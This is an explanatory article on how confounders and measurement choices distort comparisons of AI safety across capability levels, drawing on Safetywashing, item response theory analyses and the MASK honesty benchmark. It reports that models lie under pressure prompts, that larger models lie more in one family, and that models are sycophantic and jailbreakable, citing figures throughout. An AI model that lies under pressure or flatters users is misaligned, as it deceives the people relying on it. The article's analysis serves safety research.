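# Confounders in comparing model safety across capability levels: training amount, RLHF intensity and benchmark saturation

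## What is compared, and how a hidden difference can mislead

To compare model safety across capability levels, researchers test AI models of differing general ability for harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour, and check whether the more capable models do better or worse. Some studies have reported that they do better, and others that they do worse. Developers and regulators can draw large conclusions from the result. If safety increased with ability, stronger models would need less separate safety work than weaker ones, and if ability reduced safety, each new generation would need more. But the models compared rarely differ only in ability. Different companies built them in different years and gave them different amounts of safety training, and any of these differences can produce a link between ability and safety that ability did not cause.

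### From base model to product

Most of the models in these studies are large language models, which developers train in two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but the developer has not yet trained it to answer questions helpfully or to refuse any.

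Everything after that is post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes its main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples of the wanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward or a penalty for each. When the reward reflects human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model usually learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. RLHF intensity is how much of this preference training a model received. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, the amount of data, or how far they let the model move from its starting point.

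*Olmo 3* (2025) documents each stage of training for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of models, from base model through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with separate branches for a chat assistant (Instruct) and a reasoning model (Think). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses most of the post-training recipe and reports its size as 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

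Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how much further training changes the safety results of a single base model. They tested twelve saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished Instruct model 3.9% and the finished Think model 7.6%. Instruct's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning then raised it. Among versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the unsafe rate ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general data. Each figure is based on one answer per request, scored by one automated judge, so the difference between 3.0% and 3.9% may be noise. Noise of that size cannot explain a spread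 of more than fifty points among versions of the same base model.

### Capability scores and safety scores

A capability score summarizes a model's general ability in one number. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculates it from models' results on twelve knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Each benchmark's scores are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores are more spread out. A model's capability score is then its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of the rescaled scores on which the models differ most. Among chat models, this number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks.

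*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures capability by averaging standardised results on just two tests: MMLU, which has exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Neither covers tool use or planning, so the score doesn't measure a model's practical skill as an agent.

A safety score is a model's result on a test of unwanted behaviour, expressed so that higher means safer. Many are calculated as one minus the unsafe rate, which is the fraction of a model's responses that a judge marks as unsafe. The judge is often another language model, and Latif and colleagues caution that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. They also chose to report harmful advice in a model's visible reasoning separately when the final answer refuses, and not to count a missing answer as a refusal.

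Other tests use different tasks. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues ran, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges which are unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and is given a harmful multi-step task. Its safety score is one minus the average share of the grading criteria it meets. A model may be good at identifying unsafe actions in a record and still carry out a harmful task.

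Both teams relate capability to safety with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' order by capability with their order by safety. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Because it uses only the order, a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of thirty. A fitted slope, the number of safety points gained or lost per point of capability, takes the size of these gaps into account.

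### Two questions that sound alike

Most of these comparisons are meant to answer a causal question, which is whether the same model would behave better or worse if it were more capable and its safety training were unchanged. Comparing released models can't answer this, because each model is available only with the training it happened to get. An experimenter would have to build the model at several levels of capability and give each version the same safety training. Even then, "unchanged" needs a definition, because the same number of training steps may move a large model and a small one different distances from their starting points.

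Whether the more capable products on sale score better on safety is a separate question. It matters to a company choosing a product, and a table of scores is enough to answer it. But the table doesn't show what would happen if a developer scaled up its model and left the safety work unchanged. Products also combine a model with safeguards around it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Two rows of a product table could therefore differ on dangerous biology requests even though the underlying model is the same.

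### Confounders, mediators and selection effects

A confounder is a factor that influences safety and also influences or correlates with capability, so the two can move together without one causing the other. For example, a developer with a large budget can pay for a larger base model and more preference data, so its models will look both more capable and safer than a poorer rival's, even if capability does nothing for safety. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that confounding is especially troublesome when the groups being compared have the confounding factor to different degrees, which is normal among AI companies.

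A mediator is a step through which capability itself changes safety. Suppose a more capable model recognises a request for a poison recipe disguised as a chemistry riddle and refuses it, while a weaker model complies. Recognising the disguise is then part of how capability affects behaviour. An analyst who compared only models that were equally good at recognising disguised requests would remove a real effect and might conclude that capability makes no difference.

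How to treat a factor depends on the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Capability led to the safeguards, which presumably led to safer behaviour. This indirect effect counts as part of the effect of capability when predicting how the next product will behave, but it must be excluded when asking how a model would behave if its safety training stayed unchanged.

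A selection effect is a distortion that arises because only some models enter the comparison. Suppose a developer puts only its strongest models through a strict safety test and withholds those that fail. Because it still releases unsafe weak models, outsiders who compare the released models will find that the strong ones are safer. Choosing which results to report can have a similar effect. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document released with the model, Anthropic mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but the results come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place unless otherwise specified.

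Four differences between models matter most in practice.

- Post-training effort can raise both scores at once, since developers use post-training to improve ability as well as conduct.
- Release date links the scores because newer models tend to be more capable and also come from developers with more experience of safety training and of the public tests.
- Developer matters because models from one company tend to share data, refusal policies and safeguards, so that six models from two companies are far from six independent observations.
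- Saturation, the state of a benchmark on which the best models score too near the ceiling to be told apart reliably, is a measurement fault and not a confounder in the strict sense, since it distorts the score without changing how any model behaves.

To adjust for post-training effort, an analyst needs a figure for it, which outsiders often lack. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Opus 5 as "rigorous" and mentions paid workers who select preferred answers, but its account of the training process doesn't give the number of training steps or comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how developers build most advanced models is limited.

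### An invented example with two developers

The figures below are invented. Developer A gives all three of its models the same light safety training, and developer B gives all three of its models the same heavy safety training. Ranks run from lowest to highest.

| Invented model | Safety training | Capability | Safety | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | light | 40 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
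| A2 | light | 50 | 57 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | light | 60 | 54 | 3 | 1 |
| B1 | heavy | 70 | 85 | 4 | 6 |
| B2 | heavy | 80 | 82 | 5 | 5 |
| B3 | heavy | 90 | 79 | 6 | 4 |

Pooling the six models suggests, reassuringly, that safety tends to rise with capability. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/210, or about +0.54, and a straight line fitted to the points rises by 0.57 safety points for each point of capability. But within each company, safety falls by three points for every ten-point increase in capability, so the rank correlation is −1 and the slope is −0.3.

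The reversal comes from the gap between the companies. B's models average 30 points more capability than A's and 25 points more safety, so a line through the two company averages has a slope of 25/30, or 0.83. The pooled slope is a weighted average of that 0.83 and the −0.3 slope within each company. About 77% of the variation in capability lies between the companies, so the 0.83 gets 77% of the weight and the pooled slope is positive. For all six models, safety equals exactly 72 minus 0.3 times capability, plus 34 if the model had heavy training. A developer who trusted the pooled line and added ten points of capability, with safety training unchanged, would expect to gain almost six points of safety but would lose three.

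Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* describes it as an extreme form of confounding, in which the combined data show the opposite result from every subgroup. Textbook cases often compare success rates, but *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) used hypothetical scenarios to show that the same kind of reversal occurs with continuous measurements.

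The within-group figure is not always the right one. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, replied to Tu and colleagues that choosing between the pooled and adjusted figures is a causal question that statistical criteria cannot settle. *Causal Confirmation Measures* gives a Covid-19 example in which the overall fatality rate was higher for non-Hispanic white people than for others, but the comparison within groups showed the opposite. Anyone who thinks longevity depends on race should treat longevity as a mediator and use the overall figure, while anyone who thinks it does not should treat it as a confounder and use the within-group figure. In the two-developer example, the slope of −0.3 is correct only because safety training is assumed to be equal within each company. If A had given each stronger model a little less safety training,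 the −0.3 would also be confounded.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models in various compressed formats and correlated the quality of their output with their safety. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence of opposing trends than it looks. If quality and safety were unrelated within each model, all six correlations would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so mixed signs would be expected. Individual cases are harder to dismiss. One compression method raised Llama 3.2 1B's quality score by 8.5 points and lowered its refusal rate by 68 points.

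*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a trend that disappeared within groups instead of reversing. The correlation between a model's confidence in its answers and the faithfulness of its written reasoning was −0.97 across languages but averaged −0.01 within single languages. The trend across languages may still have a real cause. If a model lacks knowledge across a whole language, that would produce a strong correlation between languages and none between individual answers. Similarly, if capability affects safety only across large gaps, comparing three models of similar capability from one company may not reveal the effect.

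## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability: the Safetywashing study

The usual measure of how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability comes from a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety. They worried about "safetywashing", or presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company that trains a larger model and sees its truthfulness score rise can advertise a safer product even if it did no safety work. The team tested dozens of open models on a large set of safety benchmarks and found that scores on around half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. They recommended that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability.

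### How the study calculates the correlation

The capability scores come from a standardised matrix B, which has one row for each model (26 for chat models) and one column for each of the twelve capability benchmarks. The scores are B · PC1, where PC1 is the first principal component, a list of twelve weights whose squares add up to 1. Benchmarks on which the models' scores rise and fall together get larger weights.

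The resulting scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, the smallest model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Zero is the group's average, so a score has meaning only relative to the other models in the group. The team analysed 27 base models separately, and the first component accounted for 78.3% of the variation among them, compared with about 71% among chat models. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post presenting the paper, asked why the team had not simply averaged the benchmarks. One author replied that an average would probably give very similar results.

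The team then tested the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. Ren and colleagues call this the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage, so 82.2% means +0.822.

A second measure, the compute correlation, replaces the capability score with the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Where no figure was public, the team estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would require 8.4 × 10²² operations. The team obtained estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. The base models ranked almost identically by compute and by capability, with a correlation of 96.5%, so the second measure adds little independent evidence.

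Safetywashing uses the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, as its example of a high correlation, at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The study treated anything below 40% as low, and the sample size supports a similar cutoff. With 26 independent models and no real relationship, about one sample in twenty would still produce a correlation beyond ±39%. The true margin is wider because the models are not independent. Eight developers made all 26, and eight of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family.

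### Which scores rose and which fell

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models | Compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 70.3% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | avoiding common misconceptions | 69.7% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | answering 80 multi-turn questions in a way people would like | 64.2% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
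| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 14.1% | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | −31.6% | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | not guessing from stereotypes | 30.8% | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −48.3% | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −65.6% | −66.8% | −66.8% |
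| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −92.5% | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The high correlations in this table belong mainly to tests of what a model knows or how well it answers. ETHICS measures whether a model can identify a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring a test's correlation with capability. For example, the BBQ bias test includes ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and a model should decline to guess. Scores on these have a −37.3% correlation with capability. When the passage does contain the answer, the test becomes reading comprehension, and the correlation is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues object that developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported the reading-comprehension half as a safety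 result.

All three bias correlations for chat models in the table fall within the range that chance could produce, so they are weak evidence for a trend in either direction. The MACHIAVELLI correlation shows a clearer trend in how the models rank, but their scores differed little, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. WMDP's safety score is inverted accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, so more knowledgeable models score as less safe.

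### Two ways to score confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration correlated almost perfectly with accuracy, while another barely correlated with it.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p(c) is the share of answers given at that confidence that turn out to be right, the score splits into two parts:

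Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

The first part is calibration error. The second, the refinement term, is large when right and wrong answers are mixed at the same confidence level, and it shrinks towards zero as a model becomes highly accurate. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a Brier score of 0.24. A second hypothetical model is right 90% of the time but always 80% confident. Its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.10. The second model is worse calibrated but has a much better (lower) Brier score because it is right more often.

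Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The figures for image classifiers were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. The difference between the two measures was less clear on other question sets. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above the study's threshold for a low correlation. The Brier score mostly ranks models of different ability by accuracy, but it remains useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since accuracy then stays roughly constant.

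### What a high correlation can mean

Algebra answers the question for the Brier score, but most benchmarks have no such decomposition. TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capability could have three explanations. The benchmark may simply measure capability. Greater capability may make models more truthful, so that the rising score reflects a real gain in safety. Or a confounder, such as the developer's budget, may raise both scores. Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation "indicates the benchmark likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes", but the correlation would be the same in all three cases. The correlation with compute doesn't distinguish between them either, because a rich developer can afford both more compute and more safety work.

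Base models offer a partial test for confounding, because differences in post-training cannot explain a trend among models that have had none. TruthfulQA's correlation was 69.7% in base models, and the gap between that and 81.2% in chat models is small enough to be chance. The sycophancy correlation was almost identical in the two groups, so larger models are more inclined to repeat a user's opinion even before they are trained on human preferences. Differences in pre-training data could still be a confounder, since a developer with more compute may also have better text.

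Post-training appears to have steepened the existing TruthfulQA trend. The slope of accuracy against capability score was 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models, about 24% higher. These slopes can't be in percentage points per unit of the published capability scores, because accuracy would then rise by more than 400 points over the chat models' range of 12.4 units. The comparison is also rough because the two groups' capability scores come from separate analyses. The trend may be steeper after post-training because more capable models learn more from the same training, or because developers put more effort into post-training their largest models. The pooled slopes are consistent with both explanations.

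Post-training changed the capabilities correlation much more for harmful requests. HarmBench consists of requests for harmful content, and its safety score here is the share of attempts that fail. For direct requests, the correlation was −65.5% in base models and −18.2% in chat models. For human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, it was −79.2% in base models and −31.4% in chat models. The base-model correlations are probably strongly negative because weak models often fail to produce anything useful, including harmful content, and these failures count as safe. Chat models have learned to refuse, and their correlations are weaker either because refusal training worked better on the more capable models or because developers differed so much in how strictly they trained refusals that these differences hid the effect of capability. In both cases, the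 weak correlation among chat models is a poor guide to the effect of capability alone, and could make that effect seem very small.

The base models can't show whether a test measures capability or a safety property that capability improves. Sometimes the test's content can settle the question. Researchers have used GPQA to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that surpass their supervisors, but GPQA is a graduate-level science exam, so its 77.7% correlation with general capability is expected.

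TruthfulQA is harder to classify. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote its 817 questions to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. They judged scaling up alone less promising for truthfulness than fine-tuning on something other than imitation of web text. Two years later, scores rose with scale. Some of the rise may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that, with the question hidden, a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version by exploiting patterns in the answers.

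*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes the benchmark creators' response, a two-option version in which the right and wrong answers match in format and length where possible. This version still contains cues. *Judging by the cover* reports that a basic statistical classifier can tell its true answers from false ones without seeing the question, using six features of the text, such as the number of words and whether the answer opens with a negation. This doesn't show that models rely on such cues, but it does make a high score harder to interpret.

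Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. This version has no answer options, so models can't pick up cues from them. In base models, the share of true answers still had a capabilities correlation of 74.7%, which suggests that larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. In chat models, the correlation was only 32.8%. A model can score well on truth alone by answering "I have no comment". When answers had to be both true and informative, the correlation for chat models rose to 72.9%. Weaker chat models seem to have given answers that were either true or informative, while stronger ones more often gave answers that were both. Users would care about that improvement, but it reflects competence as much as honesty. In their post, the team recommended building tests that measure honesty separately from accuracy, which the later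 MASK benchmark is meant to do.

### The authors' answer to the confounding objection

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argued that release date could confound the correlations. If newer models have had better safety training, the correlations may reflect changes in training practice over time more than properties of the benchmarks. The commenter added that a correlation could reverse for the same reason, since WMDP would start to correlate positively with capability if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models. A benchmark's creator could also lower its correlation with capability by choosing models that had received a lot of safety training.

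The author who replied conceded most of this, writing that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used and do not imply causation, but are a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. This is a weaker claim than the paper's statement that a high correlation means a benchmark measures capability.

The same author thought the method makes most sense when every model comes from one class, or even one family. Models belong to the same class if their developers used the same mix of techniques, such as RLHF or adversarial training. An earlier draft gave more space to comparing models within a class. Splitting base models from chat models is a crude way to do this, and the author said the differences between those two groups were smaller and less consistent than the team expected. But the 26 chat models in the study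 are hardly a single class, since they range from lightly tuned models to Llama-2 Chat, which Meta gave extensive safety training.

Restricting the comparison to one family removes most of these differences but leaves few models. Qwen-1.5, the largest family in the study, has eight chat models from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 74% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Later studies that looked within developers found no consistent trend. Wang and colleagues found correlations that varied in sign and averaged near zero in their audit of agent-safety tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Five of the newer models misbehaved less often than their predecessors, and four misbehaved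 more often. Even models from one developer may differ in safety training, since a company may change its methods between releases.

### How far the 2024 results carry over

The figures in the table describe open models from 2023 and 2024, and the team didn't expect them to last. In their post, they noted that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicted that sycophancy would change similarly. When the team calculated GPT-4o's capability score for an appendix, it was already well above that of every open model in the study. The method is still in use, but the individual correlations are now mainly of historical interest.

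For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest recent analysis of safety scores, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and places each model on a scale. The team applied this method to each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the results of the 134 models with complete data.

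If general ability pushed every safety score in the same direction, a single factor would account for most of the differences between models. In the factor analysis, one factor explained 47% of these differences and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A truthfulness factor, based partly on TruthfulQA, was almost unrelated to strictness of refusal. These results agree with the wide spread of correlations that Ren and colleagues found. But the factor analysis did not include a capability score, so it can't show whether TruthfulQA scores still correlate with capability in 2026 models. The team also cautions that it isn't clear from the data whether to use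 two factors or three.

These results mean that the correlation between capability and an average of several safety tests will depend on which tests are included. It can depend just as much on the mix of questions within a single test. In the 2024 data, HarmBench's correlation with capability differed between kinds of harm. Under one type of automated jailbreak, it was −26.3% for biological and chemical requests and −56.8% for misinformation.

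In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and singled out HarmBench's overall rate as a number that hides such differences. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, usually without regard to how serious each failure is, and 81% cover only known risks chosen in advance. Only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A benchmark can therefore be unrelated to capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and still be a poor measure of safety, and they acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove quality.

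To bring scores closer to real risk, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of requests involving hate or toxicity and 15.2% of those involving sexual content, about three times the rate. They estimate that such requests make up 0.14% and 5.93% of conversations, respectively, so by their formula exposure is about 130 times higher for sexual content. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) This weighting could change which of two models ranks as safer, and therefore the correlation between safety and capability, without any change in either model's behavior.

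## Do more capable models lie less? The MASK honesty scores

Tests such as TruthfulQA mix honesty with knowledge, so researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure honesty separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) found that models trained with more computing power lied more often, but a later analysis of the public leaderboard found that models with higher capability scores lied less.

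### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the same model gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model receives a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation where honesty conflicts with another goal. For instance, the instructions may privately give the model facts and encourage it to contradict them when answering the user.

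In separate conversations, the testers ask the model three times, in neutral terms, about the proposition. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model reads each response and records which position it takes, and a program compares the recorded positions.

- The answer is honest if the statement under pressure matches the belief.
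- It is a lie if the two differ.
- It is evasive if the model takes no clear position under pressure. The leaderboard also puts a model with no consistent belief in this class.

Accuracy compares the belief with the truth. A model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest.

The automated classification is fairly reliable. It agreed with the team's hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. When the team removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies matched the classification in 83.6% of cases.

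MASK checks only a single proposition, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same response, so MASK undercounts deception. The paper describes this as less of a problem when comparing models, since differences between them will probably still show. That is reasonable if the undercount is similar for every model. If stronger models more often mislead without contradicting the chosen proposition, MASK will overstate their honesty relative to weaker models.

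### The original finding, and what the score rewards

Ren and colleagues compared training compute with MASK results for 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Accuracy rose with compute (rank correlation +87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). They concluded that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning more than from capabilities gained in pre-training. That may be right, but they didn't measure fine-tuning, so the correlations alone can't establish it.

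The honesty score in this comparison is one minus the share of lies. A model therefore gets full credit when it evades the question or has no stable belief, and small models often have no stable belief. The team's full results show how much this affects the comparison. The last three columns below are calculated from the team's figures for honest answers and lies.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Did not lie | Honest, as share of honest and lies |
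|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 56.5% | 38% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores more than 13 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on "did not lie", although Claude gave honest answers more than three times as often. Grok 2 and Llama 3.2 1B were honest about equally often, yet their "did not lie" scores differ by 50 points. The two measures can rank even models of the same generation in opposite order, as Llama 3.1 405B lied much less than Llama 3.1 70B but was also honest less often.

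A reader of the team's announcement post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, proposed the measure in the last column, which leaves out evasive answers and missing beliefs. The reader calculated that the correlation between accuracy and honesty weakened from −72% to −57% under this measure. A co-author replied that both measures are valid, but that dropping different examples for different models might make the comparison unfair. The co-author also wanted evasion to count as not lying, since a model that always evades never states a falsehood, but conceded that some evasive answers mislead by omission.

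Ren and colleagues ran a similar check, removing the cases without a belief but keeping the evasive ones, and the negative correlation with compute weakened. It disappeared on a stricter version, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. In a footnote to the announcement, the team therefore claims only that honesty does not improve with scale, and says it isn't confident that honesty declines.

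The full results also allow a comparison within one family, since they cover seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Qwen 2.5 size | Honest | Lie | Honest, as share of honest and lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 51% |
| 1.5B | 25.7% | 26.9% | 49% |
| 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 48% |
| 7B | 28.9% | 39.0% | 43% |
| 14B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 36% |
| 32B | 28.7% | 43.9% | 40% |
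| 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 32% |

The rank correlation between size and not lying is −0.96, the same as for the measure in the last column, so unstable beliefs can't fully explain the negative trend. The share of honest answers shows almost no trend with size (+0.14). Larger models lied more and gave fewer evasive or inconsistent answers.

This may be because larger models are better at doing what the prompt asks. On a yes-or-no proposition, a model whose answers were unrelated to its beliefs would still contradict them about half the time, which is close to the smallest model's result. The largest model contradicted its belief in about two-thirds of the cases where it took a position, so the pressure clearly affected its answers. The older Qwen 1.5 family doesn't show a steady trend. Its 110-billion-parameter model lied about as often as its 7-billion-parameter model, at 35.6% and 35.1%.

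### The leaderboard analysis

*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the "did not lie" scores from the MASK leaderboard with three measures of capability: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) and LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks).

| Capability measure | Correlation, all entries (95% interval) | Entries | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro (95% interval) | Entries |
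|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) | 28 | 0.32 (−0.05 to 0.65) | 25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.70) | 26 | 0.58 (0.29 to 0.75) | 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 (0.15 to 0.71) | 24 | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.78) | 22 |

The author removed Gemini 2.5 Pro because it lied unusually often for its capability. Removing a model because it doesn't fit the trend strengthens the trend, so the figures for all entries are the better guide. But those figures are flawed too, because the analysis must have counted Gemini 2.5 Pro more than once. Removing it eliminated three entries from each of two comparisons and two from the third.

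Other models may also have been counted more than once, because the leaderboard lists some of them in several rows. Scale Labs' *MASK* page lists o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with scores of 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice, at 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it. Counting such rows as separate models makes the intervals too narrow. By the standard formula, the interval around LiveBench's 0.47 would include zero if the 24 entries were equivalent to 17 or fewer independent models, and the interval for ARC-AGI-1 would include zero at 14 or fewer.

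Evasion probably distorts this analysis less than it distorts the original one. Scale Labs reports that about 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or lack a belief, depending on the model. That ten-point spread can't account for most of the gap between leaderboard scores in the low 40s and scores above 95. In the original study, which included very small models, the share of such responses reached 73%.

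The way the contributors collected the prompts could also favour newer models. They wrote pressure prompts to make seven models from 2024 lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. A prompt that worked on those models may fail on a later one only because nobody adapted it. Since later models also tend to be more capable, this would raise the correlation between capability and honesty. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect.

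The two results can both be true. The original study compared honesty with training compute and included many small models, while the post compared it with benchmark scores among mostly newer, stronger models. Honesty could fall with size among models with similar training and still be higher in the newest models if their developers put more effort into training them to be honest.

### Could the amount of RLHF explain it?

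*Smarter Models Lie Less* asks whether "amount of RLHF" might create the apparent relationship between capability and honesty. It could, if the developers of the most capable models also do the most preference training and that training makes models more honest.

A partial correlation estimates what would remain. In effect, the analyst uses a straight line to predict capability from post-training effort, does the same for honesty, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With C for capability, H for honesty and E for effort, the formula is:

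r(C,H given E) = [r(C,H) − r(C,E) × r(H,E)] / √[(1 − r(C,E)²) × (1 − r(H,E)²)]

No one has measured E for these models, so the correlations with effort have to be invented. Suppose effort correlates 0.7 with capability and 0.6 with honesty. The numerator for LiveBench is then 0.47 − 0.42 = 0.05, the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.57, and the correlation falls from 0.47 to about 0.09. Even with 24 independent models, the 95% interval around that figure would run from about −0.34 to +0.48. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

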